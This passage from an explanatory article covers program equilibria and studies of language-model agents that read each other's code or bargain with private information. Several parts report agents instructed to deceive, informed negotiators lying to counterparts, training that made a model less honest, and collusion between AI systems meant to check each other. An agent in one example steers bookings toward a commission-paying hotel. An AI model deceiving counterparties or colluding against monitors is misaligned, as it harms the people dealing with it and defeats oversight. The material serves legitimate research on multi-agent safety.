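| **Information about behavior** | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1 |
| **Information about code** | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and information about behavior, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled and cooperated about 20% of the time. If the unsolved problem in logic has the opposite answer to the one assumed, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

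These numbers depend on the choice of eight programs and aren't estimates for real software. Cooperation also isn't always desirable. Duclaux and colleagues are concerned with AI systems that are supposed to check on each other. Mutual cooperation between those systems would mean collusion, so a designer might want to keep transparency below the threshold.

The content of the information players have about each other's programs matters, as well as the amount. Suppose each player can replace any program with another that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player wants. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the outcomes of pure program equilibria are then exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. Black-box testing can allow such replacements, because a program that behaves well on test inputs may behave differently on others.

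A player could use this gap by showing DupocBot to its opponent and secretly running DefectBot. With the original payoffs, it would earn 5 against DupocBot while the switch stayed hidden and 1 once the opponent discovered it. A player that actually runs DupocBot earns 3, so the switch is better only if the opponent knows about it in fewer than half of all rounds. A player that refuses to show any code does worse, earning at most 1, because DupocBot can't prove anything about a program it can't read and therefore defects.

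### Objections to relying on readable programs

Readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two players who both submit DefectBot are still in equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone. But they have little reason to keep submitting it, because DupocBot also earns 1 against DefectBot and earns 3 against another DupocBot. In a population containing only these two programs, DupocBot earns more on average if it has any chance of meeting another DupocBot. Trolls, which cooperate with DefectBot but not with DupocBot, can reverse this advantage. DefectBot earns 5 against a troll and DupocBot earns only 1, so DefectBot earns more on average if trolls are more than half as common as DupocBots.

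Cooper and colleagues call the equilibria in Tennenholtz's proof "very brittle" because they rely on exact matching. DupocBot and Oesterheld's program are much less brittle, but even experts can find them hard to analyze. Critch and colleagues describe a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would lead the opponent to defect, and they expected it to cooperate with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues show that with a large enough k, it defects against everyone. If the program finds a proof of "if I cooperate, the opponent defects", it defects, and the statement is then true because the program doesn't cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists.

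The folk theorems also allow so many equilibria that players may not know which one to choose. Two players who want to cooperate but write different exact-match programs earn 1 each. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and a seller in an office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They suggest that the two can talk first. The first section showed that an announcement alone binds nobody, but here the players only need to use it to agree on which programs to submit, because the programs then check each other.

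Some of these equilibria are very unequal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player can earn 4⅓ while the other earns 1, the same as from mutual defection. This makes extortion possible. Suppose a player publishes a program that cooperates 40% of the time with anyone who always cooperates with it, and defects against everyone else. An opponent who reads the program before choosing its own earns 1.2 by always cooperating and 1 by refusing, so it cooperates, and the extorter earns 4.2.

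By the folk theorems, no equilibrium gives the victim less than its minimum payoff. A player can also refuse extortion in advance by committing to DupocBot, which defects because it can't prove that the extorter will cooperate. Both players then earn 1. If some opponents are committed to DupocBot and the rest read the extorter's program and give in, extortion earns more than fair cooperation only when fewer than 37.5% are committed. But a player who hasn't committed before the extorter publishes its program loses 0.2 by refusing, so the outcome depends heavily on who commits first.

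### What happens to the equilibrium default

Cooper and colleagues note that Nash equilibrium and similar concepts weren't developed for mutually transparent players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Nash default is to defect, which guarantees a payoff of at least 1. DupocBot has the same guarantee because it defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Compared with DefectBot, which always defects, it earns 2 more against another DupocBot and 2 less against a program that always cooperates. An agent that expects others to read its code and respond to it therefore has good reason to submit a conditional program that falls back on the Nash action, instead of one that always plays it.

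The case for the Nash default still holds when opponents can't read the program, or can't tell whether the program they read is the one that will run. It also holds under full transparency in two-player zero-sum games. The two players' minimum payoffs add up to zero, so neither can get more than its minimum without pushing the other below theirs. A program equilibrium can therefore produce only the payoffs that ordinary equilibrium play guarantees, as long as neither program can predict the other's random draws.

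## Language-model agents that see each other's code or private information

People wrote the programs in the previous section and worked out by hand how those programs would behave. Language models can now write such programs and read the ones that opponents submit. They also bargain in plain language, and when they do, an agent may know what the other side wants without knowing how it will act.

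### Predicting what a program will do

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well models understand 239 programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model had to predict whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers masked the programs by removing comments and giving the programs uninformative names. For an obfuscated version, they also replaced variable and function names with random strings. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on both versions, predicting 88.0% of the masked programs and 84.2% of the obfuscated ones correctly. It must have followed the logic of the code, since the obfuscated programs had almost no meaningful names left.

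Models made more mistakes about programs that randomize. Even o4-mini misjudged about one masked program in eight, so an agent that relied on its predictions would sometimes cooperate with a defector. The test also used only one very simple opponent. A program that reads its opponent's code can treat every opponent differently, which makes it harder to predict.

### Agents that rewrite their programs

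In a second experiment, pairs of agents running the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each pairing had ten runs of ten rounds. In every round, the two programs played a ten-move game, and the agents then rewrote them. One game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players collect colored coins on a grid. A player earns 1 point for taking a coin of its own color and loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of that color.

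The agents had three kinds of instructions. Another model, GPT-4o, classified what their programs did. The last two columns show what happens in a simulated population where types become more common if they earn more than average.

| Agent's instructions | Typical programs | Coin Game | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize payoff without deceiving or exploiting | Defend against exploitation, sometimes copy the opponent's logic | Dies out | Can take over |
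| Maximize payoff, using deception where it helps | Try most often to exploit, sometimes include code meant to mislead | Dies out | Can take over |
| Maximize payoff | Mix defense and exploitation | Takes over | Not a stable outcome |

All three types of agent earned the most against cooperative agents. The other two types exploited cooperative agents only moderately, and deceptive agents didn't earn much more than the opponents they tried to deceive.

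Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperative agents do well in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit for tat is effective there and easy to program. The Coin Game requires planning on a grid, which is harder to program. A deceptive agent can also submit tit for tat, so a population of deceptive agents may still cooperate much of the time.

### Reading the current program or the last one

Each agent in the experiment could use its opponent's code in two ways. The agent's program received the opponent's current program as an input and could act on it. Before writing its own program, the agent could also study its opponent's code from the previous round. Only the first is inspection of a binding policy, because the opponent can no longer change the program being run, whereas the old code is just detailed evidence of past behavior.

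Suppose an opponent's last program cooperated with everyone. If an agent responds with a program that always defects, it could earn 5 per move, but it earns only 1 if the opponent has also switched to defection. If the agent responds with a program that always cooperates, it earns 0 if the opponent has switched to defection. A program that reads the opponent's current code can avoid both mistakes.

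Kimi-K2's programs relied on the opponent's current code most in the first round, when there was no earlier code or play to study, and much less after that. The agents still responded to each other, since only 9.9% of the programs in later rounds showed no link to the opponent's previous program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents mostly dropped the parts of their programs that analyzed code and used versions of tit for tat, which need only the record of moves. The cooperation in this experiment therefore came more from repetition than from program equilibrium.

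In earlier work, *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2020) studied whether simpler learners that can see each other's policies learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents that only adjusted their policies to raise their own payoff always ended up defecting. Agents that also anticipated how the other would learn could reach mutual cooperation, with policies like Oesterheld's program, which usually simulates its opponent and copies the result. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite this work as showing that transparent learners don't reach cooperation, but that is true only of the agents that didn't anticipate each other's learning.

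### Writing a response to known code

Most learning agents are neural networks, whose policies consist of up to billions of numbers that another agent can't interpret. Two networks with very different numbers can also behave alike. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, avoid this problem by having o4-mini write each agent's policy as source code. One agent's program stays fixed while o4-mini writes the other's in response and revises it using the payoffs and any error messages from running the two together. The agents then swap roles. At the end, the method keeps the pair of programs with the highest total payoff.

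One test was the Climbing Game, in which both players receive the same payoff:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Suppose the column player knows that its partner will choose row 1 or row 2. Column 1 is its best choice only if it is more than 73% (30/41) sure of row 1, because a mismatch loses 30. With less confidence it should usually choose column 3, which can't lose anything. A player that can read its partner's program doesn't have to guess. The agents in the experiment found the best outcome almost immediately in this game (11 each) and in two other coordination games. In a harder task, where two agents had to meet on a grid to collect food, the results were unstable and got worse in the later steps.

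Both agents had the same goal in all of these tasks, so the results show that reading code helps agents coordinate, but not whether they would exploit what they read. The model sees the other agent's code only while writing its own program. The finished program is an ordinary best response to a known policy because, unlike DupocBot, it doesn't take the other agent's code as an input.

### Does knowing more help a bargainer?

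Two studies from May 2026 examined agents that know something private about the other side. In the first, *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a buyer and a seller negotiate over a cheap item such as a kilogram of rice. Each has a reservation price, the worst price at which it should still trade. In each of up to six rounds, both name a price and send a message. Once the buyer offers at least what the seller asks, they trade at the midpoint of the offer and the asking price. The trade price determines how they split the surplus, which is the gap between their reservation prices.

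The researchers revealed the other side's reservation price to both agents, to only one, or to neither. An uninformed agent knew only the range that the other's price came from. Each of five models bargained against a copy of itself 80 times per condition. Theory for similar games predicts that an informed agent facing an uninformed one takes most of the surplus, but the models did the opposite. The table gives each side's share of the surplus in percent, counting failed negotiations as zero.

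| Model | Seller: neither knows | Seller: only seller knows | Seller: both know | Buyer: neither knows | Buyer: only buyer knows | Buyer: both know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 47 | 29 | 48 | 53 | 32 | 52 |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 46 | 28 | 44 | 52 | 35 | 56 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 51 | 33 | 46 | 49 | 37 | 53 |
| **GPT-5.5** | 56 | 41 | 50 | 44 | 33 | 50 |
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 60 | 42 | 43 | 40 | 35 | 56 |

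In all ten comparisons, an agent got a smaller share when it alone knew the other side's price than when neither side knew the other's. The informed agent did better when the other side knew its price too, though the Qwen seller gained very little. The instructions in the experiment supplied the true prices, whereas an agent that revealed its price in a message would have to convince the other side that it was telling the truth.

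Suppose a seller of rice will accept $1.65 or more and a buyer will pay up to $2.55. An uninformed buyer knows only that the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10, so it may open near $1.20, which the seller would never accept. Uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's limit in 66% to 71% of trials, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides were informed. They made larger concessions later but still finished ahead. Informed agents opened less aggressively and gave up more. If the two sides split the gains in the average proportions found for Claude Sonnet 4.6, this seller would gain 43 cents when both sides knew the limits and 26 cents when only the seller did. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare the buyer's ignorance to a commitment to a tough position.

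Informed agents also tried to mislead their opponents, but the deception didn't win them a better price. A judge model rated their honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (complete openness), and their average scores were between 1.0 and 1.3.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its own profit. Training as an informed buyer moved the average price in its favor by about 45% of the surplus, and training as an informed seller did so by 35% or 47%, depending on the method. Honesty fell in both roles. In one version the trained seller's average price was above the buyer's limit, so buyers typically lost money. A model can therefore learn to bargain much harder, and informed agents may not keep doing poorly. The experiment doesn't show training reversing the advantage for uninformed agents, though, because untrained Qwen3-8B hadn't shown that advantage.

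In the second study, *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including price, warranty and delivery date. An informed agent received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. Each condition had 100 negotiations, and scores ran from 0 for an agent's walk-away point to 1 for its ideal contract.

| Who knows the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
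|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| **Only the buyer** | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| **Only the seller** | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| **Both** | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller was informed, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. These scores appear to cover only completed deals. If failed negotiations count as 0, informing the seller lowers the seller's average from 0.39 to 0.31 and leaves the buyer's at about 0.56.

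The agents had been told the other side's priorities and identified them early and accurately in their reasoning, but when they gave way on one, they usually failed to get something they valued in return. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to state, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted back. This didn't make deals more efficient, and among informed agents the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%.

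### A known limit is not a known policy

An agent that knows the other side's reservation price knows which deals the other side should accept, but not how it will bargain. A seller who knows that the buyer can pay $2.55 doesn't know whether the buyer will stop at $1.90 or go up to $2.50. If the seller could read the buyer's policy and found that the buyer bids $2.40 in the last round, the seller could wait, ask for $2.40 and keep 75 cents of the 90-cent surplus.

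The buyer could instead publish a binding policy never to bid more than $1.70. The seller would then do best to ask for $1.70 and gain 5 cents, leaving the buyer with 85 cents. If the buyer followed the same policy in secret, the seller might hold out for more until time ran out, and both would get nothing. Revealing a reservation price and revealing a policy can therefore have opposite effects on a bargainer. The two studies tested only the disclosure of preferences, so we can't infer from them how well models exploit a policy they can read.

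An agent can also try to infer its opponent's policy from past negotiations. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use one model to imitate the opponent, based on transcripts of earlier encounters. Before each move, the agent thinks of five strategies, plays out the rest of the negotiation against the imitation with each, and chooses the strategy with the best result.

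The accuracy of the simulations depends on the accuracy of the imitation. If the opponent has five turns left and the imitation's probabilities for each reply are off by at most 5 percentage points, a theorem in the paper implies that the simulated payoff of any strategy is off by at most 25% of the largest possible payoff. In the experiments, the imitation became more accurate as transcripts accumulated.

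Simply giving a model the transcripts usually didn't help. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash bargained 20 times, performance mostly stayed the same. With the simulation method, Claude, Qwen and Llama models improved on their ordinary play in all twelve combinations of model, game and role or order of play. The method beat the alternatives in eleven of them, although some of the differences were small relative to the margin of error. In a trading game where both sides could gain, total payoffs were highest when both used the method.

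This is hidden adaptation, and it works without access to the opponent's code. An agent that keeps its policy private but behaves consistently may therefore reveal much of that policy after enough encounters. Like the learners discussed earlier, the method could be steered by an opponent that knows about it. Liu and colleagues tested it against several adaptive opponents, but not against one that deliberately misled it in early negotiations to gain more later.

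### Making a limit verifiable

The buyer's $1.70 limit works as a commitment only if the seller can verify it. Writing the limit into a language model's instructions isn't enough, because the model may not follow them. Publishing the model's weights would let others run a copy, but it wouldn't prove that the limit always holds.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes checking each of an agent's actions instead of the agent itself. The agent works inside a system called the Airlock, which controls its access to the outside world. The Airlock carries out an action only if the agent supplies a correct mathematical proof that the action keeps to the contract. Both parties can verify beforehand which Airlock software is running. Under the paper's assumptions, the contract's limits hold even if the agent is malicious.

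In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. Under the contract, the agent may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The parties agree in advance on a model that will rate the hotels. The Airlock holds the passport and a separate €300 fee for the agency.

The agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The Airlock rejects the request because the hotel has no rating. The agent asks for one and gets a 5, and asking again returns the same recorded answer. It then gets a rating of 8 for the Hotel Aurora and books the first night there for €900. Later, the agent receives a fraudulent email with instructions to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock blocks that too. The Airlock also withholds the agency's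 fee while the visa is pending. Once the agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa granted, the agency gets its €300 without further approval from the family.

The proofs don't show how the agent chooses among permitted actions. Suppose two hotels rated 8 have rooms for the remaining nights, one at €400 a night and the other at €550, and the second pays the agency a 10% commission. The total would be €1,700 with the first and exactly €2,000 with the second, so the agent can prove that either choice is within the budget. The proof for the second hotel is the same whether the agent chose it for its location or for the €110 commission. The proof covers only the effects of the booking, and many strategies lead to the same booking.

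Such a contract commits the agent to a set of permitted policies without specifying which one it uses. The family can read a log of accepted requests, so it may notice over many trips that the agency favors certain hotels. The log would show the requests to rate the Belvedere, but not the rejected attempt to book it. The family could also add a clause requiring the cheapest hotel with a sufficient rating, which would make more of the policy public and leave less room for hidden preferences.

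The guarantee is only as good as the contract and its description of the world. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring the dates to match. A hotel could also word its description to get a better rating from the model. The paper proves its guarantees for one agent under one contract but doesn't test whether agents can find the proofs fast enough or whether people can write suitable contracts at a reasonable cost.

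### When the commitment is a threat

The buyer's $1.70 limit would be easy to enforce this way, since the agent would only have to prove that each bid is no higher. The seller would then face a take-it-or-leave-it offer that gives the buyer almost the whole surplus. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that being able to make credible commitments also enables threats and extortion, such as ransomware.

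Suppose an attacker locks files worth 100 to the victim and demands 60 to unlock them. If the victim thinks the attacker has only a 50% chance of keeping its word, the expected value of paying is 0.5 × 100 − 60 = −10, so the victim refuses. If a contract guarantees that payment unlocks the files, paying is worth 100 − 60 = 40, so the victim pays. The guarantee lets the victim recover the files, but it also makes the attack profitable. As with extortion between programs, the victim could deter the attack by first making a public commitment never to pay.

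Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that an agreement may benefit its parties but harm others. They suggest that certain contracts could require additional approval or disclosure before an Airlock enforces them.
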